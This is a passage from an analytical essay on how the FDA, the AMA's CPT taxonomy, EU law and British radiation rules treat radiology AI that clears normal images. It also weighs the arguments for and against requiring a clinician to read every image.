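In October 2025, Harrison.ai petitioned the FDA to exempt some radiology software from 510(k) clearance. The FDA's notice of the petition, *Medical Devices; Exemption from Premarket Notification*, covers both triage software and software that helps detect or diagnose disease. Under the exemption, manufacturers would have assessed the risks of their own devices and planned their own monitoring after sale. Most of the more than 45 public comments opposed the exemption, and the FDA denied the petition on 1 April 2026.

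The FDA's 16-page reply, described by Carey in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, addressed whether an earlier clearance showed that a company could be trusted with its next product. The agency said that over several years it had put every application under one product code on hold, in each case partly because of problems with performance tests or results. Many of those applicants already had an authorisation for similar software. The agency also argued that it had no legal power to grant the 510(k) exemption (Al-Faruque, 2026, *This Week at FDA*).

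The petition also argued that radiologists would readily notice changes in the software by looking at the images. The FDA replied that nobody may know whether a patient has the disease until after the software has contributed to a misdiagnosis. With a screening mammogram, a radiologist may need a biopsy to tell a true alarm from a false one. The agency therefore did not accept human oversight as a substitute for review before sale, even for software that only reorders a reading list. It suggested that companies instead use predetermined change control plans, in which the FDA agrees in advance to specified changes to a product.

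### Autonomy in American billing codes

American doctors bill for their work with codes from Current Procedural Terminology (CPT), which the American Medical Association (AMA) maintains. CPT's Appendix S classifies software as assistive, augmentative or autonomous. This gives insurers a common description of what the software contributes, but it does not authorise a product or oblige an insurer to pay for it. According to the AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*, the number of codes classified this way has grown from one in 2021 to 43.

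The panel accepted a revision in May 2026 because applicants and reviewers had found the boundaries unclear, especially between assistive and augmentative software. The table compares the AMA's *Appendix S Artificial Intelligence Taxonomy for Medical Services and Procedures* (2025) with the new wording in the AMA's *CPT Appendix S*. "Physician" here includes other qualified health professionals.

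| Category | 2025 wording | Revision accepted in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Detects relevant data without analysis or conclusions; a physician must interpret and report | Provides relevant data without deriving a score or category and without an interpretation; a physician must interpret and report |
| Augmentative | Analyses or quantifies data to produce a clinically meaningful output; a physician must interpret and report | Derives a score or category different in kind from the input, without an independent interpretation; a physician may or may not need to interact with the software |
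| Autonomous | Interprets data and reaches conclusions without concurrent physician involvement | Derives scores or categories and interprets them without concurrent physician involvement; should establish a definitive diagnosis, or recommend or initiate management |
| Autonomous, Level I | Offers diagnosis or management options; a physician must act to implement them | Recommends a diagnosis or management; a physician decides whether to implement or reject it |
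| Autonomous, Level II | Initiates diagnosis or management, with an alert or a chance to override | Recommends management; a physician must have a reasonable chance to stop the action before it happens |
| Autonomous, Level III | Initiates management; a physician must take the initiative to contest it | Initiates management automatically and continues unless a physician intervenes; a physician must review its performance |

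In this scheme, software is autonomous if it does the interpreting, even if a physician has to act afterwards. At Level I, in both versions, the recommendation has no effect until a physician accepts it, so an autonomous system can have a human in the loop. At Level III, the human is on the loop. A doctor may therefore still consider the result when a clinic tells a patient that it uses "autonomous" software.

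The revision may also reclassify some triage software. Under the 2025 wording, an autonomous conclusion could be a likelihood of disease that a physician then used to establish a diagnosis. The new wording lists phrases such as "likelihood of" under assistive software, and autonomous software should provide a definitive diagnosis or specific management. A program that reports a likelihood of lung cancer could therefore have been autonomous before and now looks assistive. If it gives the same estimate as a risk score, however, it has derived a parameter and is augmentative, so the same calculation can fall into different categories depending on the form of its output.

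The 2025 wording required a physician to interpret and report the output of augmentative software. The new definition also drops that explicit requirement. A physician might instead adjust the software's settings, or use its score in a separate service such as planning an operation. The revision loosens the wording here, although the AMA presents it as a clarification.

### Device class and human oversight in the European Union

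The EU's Medical Device Regulation sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, and its Rule 11 covers software. Software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is in class IIa by default. It is in class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention, and in class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. An independent notified body must assess devices in class IIa and above.

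Rule 11 has no separate test for autonomy, so software whose output a radiologist checks on every image can end up in the same class as software that clears images. The evidence required will still differ, because each manufacturer must show that its device is safe for its intended use. Vara's certification in 2026 shows that a product intended to clear images can pass this assessment.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, deals with human control more directly. As adopted in 2024, it treats a medical device that uses AI as high-risk if device law requires a notified body to assess it. Most image-reading software meets this condition. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, detect malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.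 Article 14 also names automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when one's own judgement would have been right, as something overseers should remain aware of. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system, such as a hospital, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties apply to the system rather than to each image. Article 14 requires oversight to match the system's risks, context and level of autonomy, which implies that some systems may act with little human involvement. Legislators required checks on individual cases where they wanted them. For remote biometric identification, two people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, but legislators set no equivalent requirement for medical images.

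The better reading of Article 14 is that supervision of the system is enough, provided that the supervisors can notice when it fails. They could not do so just by watching a list of "normal" labels, so the hospital would need to check a sample of cleared images or follow up later diagnoses. The overseer's power to reject an output in any particular situation could support a stricter reading, because when software clears a mammogram, no doctor knows about the case in time to use that power. However, Article 14 requires such powers only as far as they are appropriate and proportionate. A hospital could also let doctors exclude certain patients in advance or reopen a cleared examination.

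Hospitals have some time to prepare for the EU AI Act's high-risk rules. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to Mills (2026) in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*. The December date applies to stand-alone uses listed in Annex III. The August 2028 date should apply to triage software, because the original Act gave AI in regulated products, including medical devices, the later of its two deadlines. The European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), also gives 2028 as the year of full effect. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that Brussels mainly gained time for itself.

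Data-protection law already applies and may be stricter. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. When such decisions use health data, they require the person's explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest. Whether a normal screening result counts as such a decision is uncertain. In a 2023 case about credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, Article 22 might still apply when a radiologist approves the software's results as a formality, although the court was not considering medicine.

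### The British rule on clinical evaluation

British law comes closer to requiring a person to read every image, at least when the imaging uses radiation. The Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017 cover X-rays, CT scans and mammograms in Great Britain. They require the employer, usually a hospital or NHS trust, to ensure that each medical exposure has a recorded clinical evaluation. This means interpreting the images and their implications for the patient, who otherwise receives radiation without any benefit.

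The regulations do not say whether software may supply this evaluation. They assign the practical tasks of an exposure to "operators", people who are authorised by the employer and adequately trained. Professional guidance treats clinical evaluation as one of these tasks. Software cannot be authorised or trained in this sense, so on the usual reading it can inform an evaluation but not provide one. A hospital would find it hard to argue that the doctor who supervises the software evaluates every image it clears, because the duty applies to each exposure and the doctor would know nothing about most of them.

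The evaluator does not have to be a radiologist. A trained radiographer can report an X-ray, and under some hospitals' procedures the doctor who requested it can look at the image and record the finding in the patient's notes. A hospital could therefore have other trained staff evaluate low-scoring X-rays and send fewer of them to radiologists. The rule also does not cover MRI, ultrasound or retinal photographs, which do not use ionising radiation. Software could clear those images without breaching the rule, though it would still have to meet other requirements.

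A similar duty exists in Europe, where a 2013 Euratom directive makes evaluating the outcome of a radiation exposure part of the practitioner's clinical responsibility. Each member state implements the directive through its own law, so a device certificate that lets a company sell clearing software across the EU does not settle whether a hospital in a particular country may rely on the software for X-rays.

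### One chest X-ray product under each scheme

Suppose a company sells software that labels some chest X-rays "normal" and leaves the others unlabelled. At Hospital A, a radiologist sees the label but reads every image. At Hospital B, the normal results are sent out without anyone reading the images.

| Scheme | Hospital A: a radiologist reads every image | Hospital B: nobody reads images labelled normal |
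|---|---|---|
| FDA radiology classes | The label has no obvious class | Outside the existing classes |
| CPT Appendix S, as revised | Augmentative, or autonomous at Level I | Autonomous, with no level that fits well |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Probably class IIb or III | Probably the same class, with evidence for use without a reader |
| Article 14 of the AI Act | People must be able to oversee the system | The same duty, but harder to meet |
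| British radiation regulations | The radiologist supplies the evaluation | Breach, unless another trained person evaluates the image |

The "normal" label does not fit the FDA's definition of triage software, which may only prioritise images, because it is a conclusion about the patient. Nor does it fit the definition of detection software, which marks suspected abnormalities, as the DeepHealth product does in Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026), because a normal X-ray contains nothing to mark. If the company removed the label and instead flagged X-rays with suspected urgent findings, it could seek clearance as triage software, using the same network and scores. Unflagged X-rays would then wait for their ordinary reading. The FDA is also considering software that drafts whole chest X-ray reports. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough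 Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026) reports that Aidoc announced the designation for one such product in June 2026.

Under the AMA's categories, the product is at least augmentative because the software derives the label "normal" from the image. If the label also counts as a definitive diagnosis that the radiologist may accept or reject, the product is autonomous at Level I, even though Hospital A's radiologist reads every image. Hospital B would come closer to Level II if it delayed each result long enough for a radiologist to stop it. Without that delay, Level III is the nearest match, but it describes software that initiates management and continues until a physician intervenes. A "normal" label on a chest X-ray often leads to no management, since the patient goes home without further tests. If the label is wrong, the harm comes from the care the patient does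 not receive.

Under the Medical Device Regulation, the software at both hospitals would probably be in a high risk class because a missed collapsed lung or lung cancer can cause serious or irreversible harm. If Hospital B were in England, it could meet Article 14 with good supervision and still break British radiation law. In an EU country, it would have to check the national rules on clinical evaluation before sending out the first result.

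## The case for a clinician answering for every image

British radiation law requires someone to evaluate every X-ray, however accurate the software is. Several radiology societies want a similar rule for medical images in general, citing safety and responsibility. The strongest form of their view is that, even though software may outperform many radiologists on average, each patient needs a clinician who could have read the image unaided, did look at it, had the power to change the result and can explain it afterwards.

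This view allows most of the designs already described. Software may mark suspicious areas, replace a second reader or send low-scoring mammograms to one radiologist instead of two, because a person still reads each image. It may also reorder the reading list, although no clinician then answers for the longer wait of patients it did not flag. The view rules out clearing and any deferral rule that accepts the software's result without a person reading the image.

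### What the professional bodies ask for

In a 2020 letter, the American College of Radiology (ACR) and the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) asked the FDA to hold off on creating a regulatory pathway for autonomous AI, meaning software that identifies normal examinations or rules out critical diseases. According to Ridley, in *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI*, the societies' chairs, Howard Fleishon and Bruce Haffty, wanted doctors to document the safety of existing products under supervision first. They wrote that software intended to remove physicians from interpretation must be as safe and effective as the physicians it replaces, which they judged to be "a long way off". Software could in principle meet that condition, so the letter supports a delay rather than a permanent ban.

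Fleishon and Haffty also said they would welcome an autonomous use. Software could look for emphysema, fatty liver or osteoporosis on scans that doctors had ordered for another reason, and send its findings straight to the patient's care team. A radiologist reads these scans anyway and a doctor can check a false alarm, but when software wrongly clears an image, nobody receives anything to check. The chairs' exception suggests that they objected mainly to losing the radiologist's reading, and less to software acting without approval.

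Later statements vary in strictness. Brady and colleagues, writing for five societies in January 2024, warn that autonomous systems carry higher risks for patients and need correspondingly more monitoring, which leaves some room for autonomy. The Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Radiologists (RANZCR), one of the five, was firmer that August. Its *Autonomous AI Position Paper* (2024) acknowledges possible gains in speed and efficiency but advocates keeping a human in the loop.

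The American College of Radiology's *Model Legislative Language* (2024), a working draft for legislators, has the strictest wording. It would let only a "qualified end-user" use imaging AI, meaning a licensed physician who can interpret the images without the software and assess whether its output is valid. She would have to check all relevant output before anyone made a decision about the patient's care. She could overrule the software without pressure from her employer, and the hospital would have to record how often this happened. A hospital could not let software clear mammograms without a physician's review under such a law. A family doctor who cannot read chest X-rays could not use software to read them for her, which might leave patients in a clinic without a radiologist worse off.

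In early May 2026 the council of the American College of Radiology (ACR) approved a practice parameter, a set of professional recommendations, written with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM). SIIM (2026) describes it as the industry's first comprehensive "operating manual" for AI in clinical work. The preview text of the *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)* keeps the requirement that users be able to interpret images unaided. It advises against communicating or permanently storing the software's output until such a user has incorporated it into the ordinary report. It also states that practices and their physicians both "ultimately bear responsibility and liability" for the physicians' care.

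The parameter is less strict than the draft law. Its preamble describes it as an educational tool that does not set a legal standard of care, and it advises practices to consider whether software should release results directly into the patient's record or only after review. All these bodies represent doctors who would lose work if software cleared images without them, so their arguments count for more here than their authority.

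### Failures in unfamiliar settings

Hospitals differ in their scanners, settings and patients. Fleishon and Haffty cited considerable research in which algorithms often performed poorly on mixed patient populations, and they saw no defined way to ensure that performance would last. The silent test in London, where an outdated threshold made the software mark far too many women, supports their concern. A threshold wrong in the other direction could have led a service to clear women who had cancer.

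Radiologists also make mistakes in new settings, but a tired or inexperienced radiologist's mistakes are limited to the images she reads. A software fault can affect every image from one type of scanner, or every hospital that installs an update. Brady and colleagues repeat a warning from a 2019 joint ethics statement that widespread use of autonomous systems can increase the risk of "systemic errors with high consequence".

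A larger version of the invented screening programme shows what having a clinician read every image would add. The programme screens 100,000 women, 600 of whom have cancer. The software clears 60,000 women, including 20 with cancer. After the programme introduces a new scanner, the number of cleared women with cancer rises to 60.

Suppose radiologists check a random 5% of the cleared mammograms. Those 3,000 images would now contain about three cancers instead of one. If the radiologists found half of them, as in the earlier example of hard images, they could not distinguish the increase from chance. If they instead read all 60,000 images and found half of the cancers, 30 women would be diagnosed, even though nobody had realised the software had deteriorated.

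At the Norwegian median of 25 seconds each, those readings would take about 417 hours, or 14 hours for each cancer found. Before the fault, the same number of hours would have found only 10 cancers, or one every 42 hours. In both periods, the readers would also have recalled some healthy women. The benefit shrinks further if automation bias leads readers to accept the software's label.

Some faults would also show up quickly without extra reading, for example as a jump in the share of images that the software clears. The argument from unfamiliar settings is therefore strongest when a service first installs the software and after it changes a scanner or software version. The argument weakens as local evidence accumulates, though a rare fault that leaves the overall scores unchanged could still go unnoticed for a long time.

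### Context and unexpected findings

People are more likely than software to realise that a result makes no sense for a particular patient, according to Brady and colleagues. One reason is that readers have information that is not in the image. *Holding AI to Account* (Procter, Tolmie and Rouncefield, 2022) describes the paper forms that British breast-screening staff used. A radiographer could note that a woman had pain in her left breast and arm and that her family doctor thought it was muscular. In another comment, a radiologist attributed a feature to hormone replacement therapy. Software that scores only the image lacks this information.

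Radiologists also report things that nobody asked them to look for. If software searches a head CT scan for bleeding and finds none, the patient may still have a skull fracture or a tumour. Software that clears images has to exclude everything important that a radiologist would have reported. The list is long for a chest X-ray, which shows the heart, lungs and bones, but short for a screening mammogram, which is used to look for a single disease. The argument from context is therefore much stronger for emergency scans and chest X-rays than for breast screening, where most women have no symptoms and a typical reading takes less than half a minute.

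Developers can narrow the difference by giving software the patient's history and earlier images. A reader's wider attention helps only if someone acts on what she notices. In Ridley's account of the letter, Fleishon and Haffty conceded that radiologists frequently see chronic diseases on scans taken for other reasons, but that these findings are often overlooked in the report and never added to the patient's list of medical problems.

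Some opponents of autonomous medicine still accept it for simple cases. *Beyond autonomy* (2026), a commentary from a radiology laboratory at Northwestern University, argues that medicine needs AI teammates and that people supply judgement in unprecedented cases. But it accepts autonomy for low-risk, high-volume classification, such as normal chest X-rays. This exception is surprising, since a chest X-ray can show so many different conditions. The exception would also permit much of what the radiology societies want to prevent.

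### Explaining a judgement to other people

A radiologist can give reasons for her reading, and colleagues can challenge them. Procter and colleagues documented how this works by combining three ethnographic studies, in which researchers observed clinicians at work. The studies covered mammogram reading, team meetings about breast cancer treatment, and a trial of early detection software.

In the reading room, radiologists compared two views of each breast, used a magnifying glass and measured features with their fingers. They judged small calcium deposits by size, shape, number and distribution. Large, coarse, round deposits are usually harmless, while tiny ones are more worrying. Specks of dust or talcum powder on the image can look like tiny deposits. The first reader wrote brief comments on the form for the second, who knew what such comments meant and could disagree.

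Explanations mattered again at the team meetings. A radiologist presented the images, a pathologist presented the tissue results, and the clinician responsible for the patient proposed a treatment or discussed one with the group. If a result was surprising, the others asked for more information. Staff wrote the decision into the patient's record during the meeting, so that colleagues could later see what the team had decided and why.

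The detection software, which was never adopted, contributed much less to this exchange. Its developers had designed it to replace the first reader, but it only marked suspicious areas and gave no reasons, so the radiologists had to work out the reasons themselves. One dismissed a row of markers because they were all on "innocent things". Another had noticed that the software often marked flaws along the edge of the film. Procter and colleagues call this accumulated experience a "biography" of the system, and warn that it was likely to be partial and inaccurate because the radiologists did not know how the software worked.

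This fieldwork predates deep learning, and the software produced many false prompts. Procter and colleagues reply that even better software would perform differently across lesions and places, and that doctors would struggle to detect this without explanations. They add that doctors need the software to give them something they can use to justify their own decisions. Both replies are persuasive when a radiologist has to accept or reject a marked area, but they give her less reason to open an image that raises no concern. Most screening images raise none, and in Norway more than 90% of examinations never reach a consensus meeting.

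The harder case is a woman who learns she has cancer a year after a normal mammogram and asks why nobody saw it. A radiologist who read the image may be able to tell her which feature he noticed and why he thought it harmless, provided he remembers or made a note. If software cleared it, another radiologist could still describe what the image shows, and the hospital could explain why it let the software decide, but nobody could tell her what reasoning about her own image led to the result.

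How much this matters depends on what the woman is entitled to. If she is entitled to know whether the hospital acted reasonably, test results and monitoring records may give her a better answer than a radiologist's recollection. Brady and colleagues similarly treat evidence as a partial substitute for explanation, suggesting that a model whose workings are hard to explain may need a higher standard of evidence, including tests at several centres.

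Radiology Business' *ACR pushes for better explainability of how AI algorithms work* (2025) reports that, at an American Medical Association meeting, the ACR also supported a resolution calling for transparency in how AI models reach decisions. Delegates did not adopt the resolution, because the association already had policies on AI.

The ethnography shows that radiologists give reasons that their colleagues understand and can dispute. It does not test whether the radiologists reached their judgements for those reasons, or whether giving reasons made their readings more accurate.

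### Matthias's responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias made the best-known version of the argument about answerability in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). He began from the principle that people are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose differently. With an ordinary machine, the operator who follows the manual has this control, and the manufacturer answers for defects.

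Machines that learn make it harder to assign responsibility for harm. Their developers do not write the rules that determine each output, nobody can read those rules from a neural network's weights, and some systems continue to change during use. Matthias argued that if such a machine causes harm, neither the manufacturer nor the operator may have had enough control to deserve the blame. In his view, society must then either stop using these machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept harms for which nobody is responsible in the usual sense.

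Suppose software clears a mammogram and the woman has cancer. The developer never saw her image, and the hospital used the product as instructed. A clinician who reads every image would fill this gap in responsibility, because she knows the facts of the case and can change the result. But she meets Matthias's conditions for responsibility only if she actually reads the image. A doctor who approves a hundred normal results without opening the images knows as little about each woman as the manufacturer does. Whether a signature gives the clinician real control and who would owe compensation are separate questions.

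Triage software fits Matthias's description only in part. Developers usually freeze its weights before release, so a hospital can measure how often it errs on past images. In the original invented programme of 10,000 women, whoever approved the threshold could expect the software to label about 2 women with cancer as low-risk, but could not know which 2. That person therefore controlled the error rate but not the individual errors, and someone who knowingly accepts an error rate can reasonably answer for it. Hospital managers are in a similar position when they decide how many doctors to employ at night.

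Some philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap. Sven Nyholm, in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018), treats self-driving cars and military robots as junior partners of the people who set their goals, supervise them and can modify or stop them, so responsibility rests with those people. Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), argues that moral responsibility is a flexible practice that can accommodate new technologies. Nyholm's reply suits triage software because hospitals choose the product and can switch it off. But it doesn't settle which of several people should answer for a particular missed cancer.

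Other replies spread the responsibility. In *Faultless Responsibility* (2016), Luciano Floridi proposes that everyone who contributed to a harmful result should, by default, bear full responsibility for it, whether or not they intended it. Radiologists have made less sweeping proposals. The joint ethics statement of 2019 placed ultimate responsibility on AI's "human designers and operators", according to AuntMinnieEurope's *European societies join in ethical AI statement*. Brady and colleagues say that accountability may extend beyond the clinician to the developer and the institution. Italian radiologists went further and wanted producers to guarantee users against liability arising from the software, AuntMinnieEurope's *Italy presents 7-point plan for ethical AI* reports.

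When many people contribute to a failure, each can blame the others. Helen Nissenbaum's *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996) applied the phrase "the problem of many hands" to this difficulty in computing. A patient with a complaint can more easily pursue one named radiologist than a developer, a hospital committee and a network engineer. But a hospital could also name one medical director to answer for every image that its software clears, so the need for a named person does not by itself require a clinician to read every image.

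### Answering for a case and answering for a system

Someone who is accountable for a case has judged that patient's image and answers for the judgement. Accountability can also apply to a system, in which case whoever chose the software, the threshold and the checks answers for the pattern of results, including the errors that those choices allow. Hospital laboratories already rely on this second kind for many blood tests. Their computers automatically release routine results that satisfy rules approved by the laboratory's director, who answers for the rules without seeing each result. The comparison is closest for imaging tasks with a single purpose, because a blood test is usually used to answer a narrower question than an X-ray.

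The four arguments differ in which kind they need:

| Argument | Does it require a clinician to read every image? |
|---|---|
| Software fails in unfamiliar settings | Yes, until the service has good local evidence; later, only if other checks would find faults too slowly |
| Readers use context and notice other findings | Yes, if the image could show many conditions; hardly, if the question is narrow and the software has the same information |
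| Clinicians can explain their judgements | Only if each patient is entitled to a clinician's reasons for her own result |
| Someone must be answerable | Only if answering for a result requires having considered that patient |

The condition in the last row expresses the most principled version of the view. A normal result is an assurance to a particular woman, and on this version somebody should have considered her before giving it. Better accuracy figures cannot refute this, because it is a claim about what clinicians owe patients. But following it takes readers' time, and may lead to missed cancers if radiologists spend hours on very low-risk images that they could have spent on difficult ones. People who hold this version need to say how much extra reading time and how many missed cancers they would accept.

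The American College of Radiology (ACR) wants accountability both for individual users and for the management of the whole system. In its *First Practice Parameter for Imaging AI* (2026), the ACR sets rules for users and also tells imaging practices to set up a governance group, keep an inventory of AI tools and their versions, test each product locally, monitor it for drift and define stop rules. These duties address faults that no single reader could recognise. A radiologist who corrects one false flag, for example, cannot tell from that case whether the product has deteriorated. The ACR council has also approved work on an accreditation programme, according to AuntMinnie's *SIIM*.

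Another reason to keep individual readings is that the college's monitoring service, Assess-AI, depends on them. It compares the software's outputs with labels that a language model extracts from radiologists' reports. A hospital that let software clear low-risk images without a radiologist would have no reports to compare for those images, and would lose this check on them. Radiologists could read a sample instead, but as in the larger version of the invented programme, a small sample may take too long to reveal a fault.

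### What forty women meant by human control

Women who attend screening disagree about the same distinction. Popic, Marinovich and colleagues (2025), in *How should artificial intelligence be used in breast screening?*, recruited 40 Australian women and excluded anyone who had experienced breast cancer herself or through a close relative or friend. The women watched three short videos about AI, breast screening and the evidence available in 2022. They then joined one of eight online groups for a 90-minute discussion of four arrangements:

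- software that supports two radiologists, who both still read every mammogram;
- software that replaces one of the two radiologists;
- triage in which software alone reads the lowest-risk mammograms;
- software that reads every mammogram alone.

All the women rejected the last arrangement. Some thought it might become acceptable in 10 or 20 years, and others said it never would. They feared losing human control and accountability, as well as radiologists' jobs and skills. They disagreed about the other three arrangements, most of all about triage.

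Women who favoured triage thought it compatible with human control because people would still decide where to use radiologists' expertise. They liked the idea of a threshold that a screening programme could adjust so that software alone read only very low-risk images. Other women thought human control meant a human decision about every mammogram, and some found triage unfamiliar enough to call it "sci-fi". In effect, this second group wanted accountability for each case, while the first was content with accountability for the system. A few suggestions fell in between, such as having people review some of the low-risk images.

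Evidence that triage was safe changed few minds among the second group, the women who believed that people should read every mammogram. This suggests that some of them objected on principle. Others set a standard that software might meet, ranging from accuracy equal to a radiologist's to 100%. Some women also opposed using software to support two radiologists who still read each image, because they worried that it would weaken the radiologists' independent judgement.

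The study cannot show how common each opinion is, because Popic and colleagues set out to explore the women's reasons and did not count how many held each view. The participants were also younger and more often university-educated than Australian women of screening age, and they judged the software on evidence that predates the results of the large screening trials. Popic and colleagues expect that greater accuracy alone will not persuade all women to accept final decisions by software if clinicians are available to do the same work. Participants who accepted that Australia was short of radiologists typically preferred triage or the replacement of one reader, while those who preferred to keep two readers for every mammogram tended not to discuss the shortage.

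## The case for letting software decide some cases alone

Like some of the Australian women, a number of researchers, hospital executives and companies would let software read the lowest-risk images alone. They argue that a health service should have each kind of image read in whichever way takes the least of clinicians' time and is still good enough. If software is as reliable as a radiologist on clearly normal mammograms, a radiologist who also reads them will find almost nothing, and could have used that time for patients whose images are difficult. Requiring a clinician to read every image then harms patients too, because some wait longer and others get a hurried reading.

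This argument holds even if software performs worse than radiologists overall, as long as a service can identify in advance the cases that the software gets right. On its own, MAMMO's software found far fewer cancers than radiologists did, yet it could take over well-chosen patients without reducing the total number of cancers found.

### Separate roles instead of joint reading

In July 2025 Pranav Rajpurkar, who studies medical AI at Harvard, and the cardiologist Eric Topol of Scripps Research published the editorial *Beyond Assistance* in *Radiology*. They started from the disappointing results of several recent studies. Many people had expected a doctor working with AI to do better than either alone, but the studies did not find this, Topol says in RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025). Rajpurkar blames two opposite mistakes, automation bias and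 what he calls automation neglect, in which radiologists dismiss correct suggestions. Telling radiologists to trust the software more would reduce automation neglect but worsen automation bias.

The editorial's remedy is to stop merging the two opinions and give software and radiologists "complementary yet separate responsibilities", in words quoted by Carey, in *Informatics leaders propose AI model integration framework*. It describes three models:

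- In the AI-first model, software does the opening part of the work, such as gathering the patient's history from the electronic record, and the radiologist then interprets the image.
- In the doctor-first model, the radiologist interprets the image, and software then drafts the report and suggests follow-up.
- In the case allocation model, software handles some cases entirely, radiologists handle others, and the two share the rest, depending on how complex and how clear each case is.

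Case allocation is the only model that lets software decide some cases alone. In Radiology Today, Rajpurkar calls it "the most promising approach". He and Topol give the example of a screening system that clears normal results and passes abnormal ones to a radiologist. They expect hospitals to switch between models. A trauma centre, for instance, might use the AI-first model to review chest X-rays overnight and the doctor-first model when teaching residents.

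The trauma example shows a weakness in the scheme. Software that gathers a patient's history does not interfere with the radiologist's judgement of the image, but software that reviews the X-ray overnight gives her a result before she looks, which can influence her in the way that separate roles were meant to prevent. Case allocation does not completely prevent this either, because a radiologist who receives only the cases that the software did not clear knows that it rated each of them as at least slightly suspicious.

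Bias among readers also does not justify clearing by itself, since a hospital could avoid that bias by hiding the software's output or not buying the software. Clearing is justified only if the software alone does as well as the readers it replaces on some recognisable group of images. The fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, in which dividing the statements worked best, offers limited support for this. For medical images, Rajpurkar and Topol ask for pilot programmes that measure accuracy, efficiency, radiologists' satisfaction and patients' later outcomes, and that publish the results openly. They also want a certification process, perhaps run by independent bodies, because judging how a product fits into clinical work goes beyond the FDA's usual role. RSNA quotes Topol as saying it is "still early" for a definitive assessment. Their editorial is therefore a better argument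 for trials of clearing than for introducing it everywhere.

### What a shortage of readers can justify

Companies and hospital executives usually argue from the shortage of radiologists instead. If two radiologists read each mammogram in a programme that screens 100,000 women, and 97% of the mammograms are normal, then 194,000 of the 200,000 readings are of normal mammograms. Yao and Chae note that screening volumes are rising as programmes invite more age groups, while many regions have too few breast radiologists. In Germany, for example, the Federal Joint Committee, which decides what public health insurance covers, drafted a change that would lower the starting age for screening from 50 to 45 and keep the upper limit at 75 (G-BA, 2026). If the age groups were of equal size, this would increase the number of women invited by about a fifth.

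The 97% figure indicates how much time a perfect sorter could save, but it is not evidence that any software can do the sorting. Nobody knows which mammograms belong to the 97% until a person or software has read them. The saving also depends on what the programme does now, as a calculation for 100,000 women shows. The calculation leaves out arbitration and assumes that software could clear 60% of the mammograms.

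| Arrangement | Human readings |
|---|---|
| Two radiologists read every mammogram | 200,000 |
| Software replaces the second reader | 100,000 |
| Software clears 60%; two radiologists read the rest | 80,000 |
| Software clears 60%; one radiologist reads the rest | 40,000 |

Using software as the second reader already halves the number of readings radiologists do. Letting software clear 60% of mammograms alone, with two radiologists reading the rest, saves only another 20,000 readings. Reading mammograms is also a small part of breast radiologists' work, as the Norwegian estimate showed. A shortage of radiologists is a more convincing reason to let software clear images alone where a service has already given up its second reader, or never had one, and patients still wait weeks for a result. It is most convincing where nobody would otherwise read the images.

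### A proposal for New York's public hospitals

Mitchell Katz, a doctor, runs NYC Health + Hospitals, the largest public hospital system in the United States. "We could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment," he told a panel organised by *Crain's New York Business* on 25 March 2026, provided that hospitals took on the regulatory challenge. Under his plan, described in Radiology Business' *CEO of America’s largest public hospital system says he’s ready to replace*, software would do the first reading and radiologists would check only the abnormal results. He expected "major savings" and wider access to breast screening. He asked the other executives why they should not all press New York State to let AI read images without a radiologist.

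Sandra Scott, who runs One Brooklyn Health, a small health system with tight finances, said that letting software decide some cases alone would be "a game-changer". David Lubarsky of the Westchester Medical Center Health Network said that, for women not at high risk, a negative result from his system's software was wrong about 3 times in 10,000.

Lubarsky's figure matches the one in the invented screening programme described earlier, and it can mislead in the same way. Suppose 60 of 10,000 women have cancer and the software gives 9,000 of the 10,000 a negative result. If 3 in 10,000 negative results were wrong, the software would miss 2.7 cancers, or 4.5% of the total. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many of those cancers a radiologist would have found. American screening usually has a single reader, so under Katz's plan nobody would read the mammograms that the software classified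 as normal. Changing New York's rules would not be enough to allow this, because the federal mammography statute requires a physician to interpret each examination.

Mohammed Suhail, a radiologist in San Diego, told Radiology Business that AI-only reading "would immediately result in patient harm and death". Any large programme will almost certainly cause some harm, with or without radiologists, so the two arrangements should be compared by the cancers each misses. Suhail also said that hospitals gladly cut costs at patients' expense when the law allows it. This is a fair warning about Katz's version of the argument, which relies as much on the cost of radiologists as on their scarcity. If a hospital can hire readers but prefers not to pay them, it will use the time that software saves to cut spending, and patients with difficult images will gain nothing.

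Rishi Seth, a neuroradiologist and chief medical innovation officer at Rad AI, which sells software to radiologists, replied at greater length in *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk*. He argues that most radiology software detects a single finding, whereas a radiologist interprets findings in light of the patient's history, symptoms and earlier scans. He puts radiologists' salaries at less than 1% of hospital operating costs, which would leave little to save. He also expects the hospital, the doctor and the vendor to dispute responsibility for an error when no radiologist is involved.

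Like the earlier argument from context, Seth's point about judgement is stronger for a complex CT scan than for a screening mammogram. His statement that current AI systems are approved only for decision support is too broad, since regulators on both sides of the Atlantic had by then authorised products that work without a reader. He thinks it "highly likely" that autonomous interpretation will become viable if it is validated in varied settings, clearly regulated and covered by a system of accountability that protects patients. His disagreement with Katz is therefore about whether those conditions have been met.

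### Vara's certificate for mammograms

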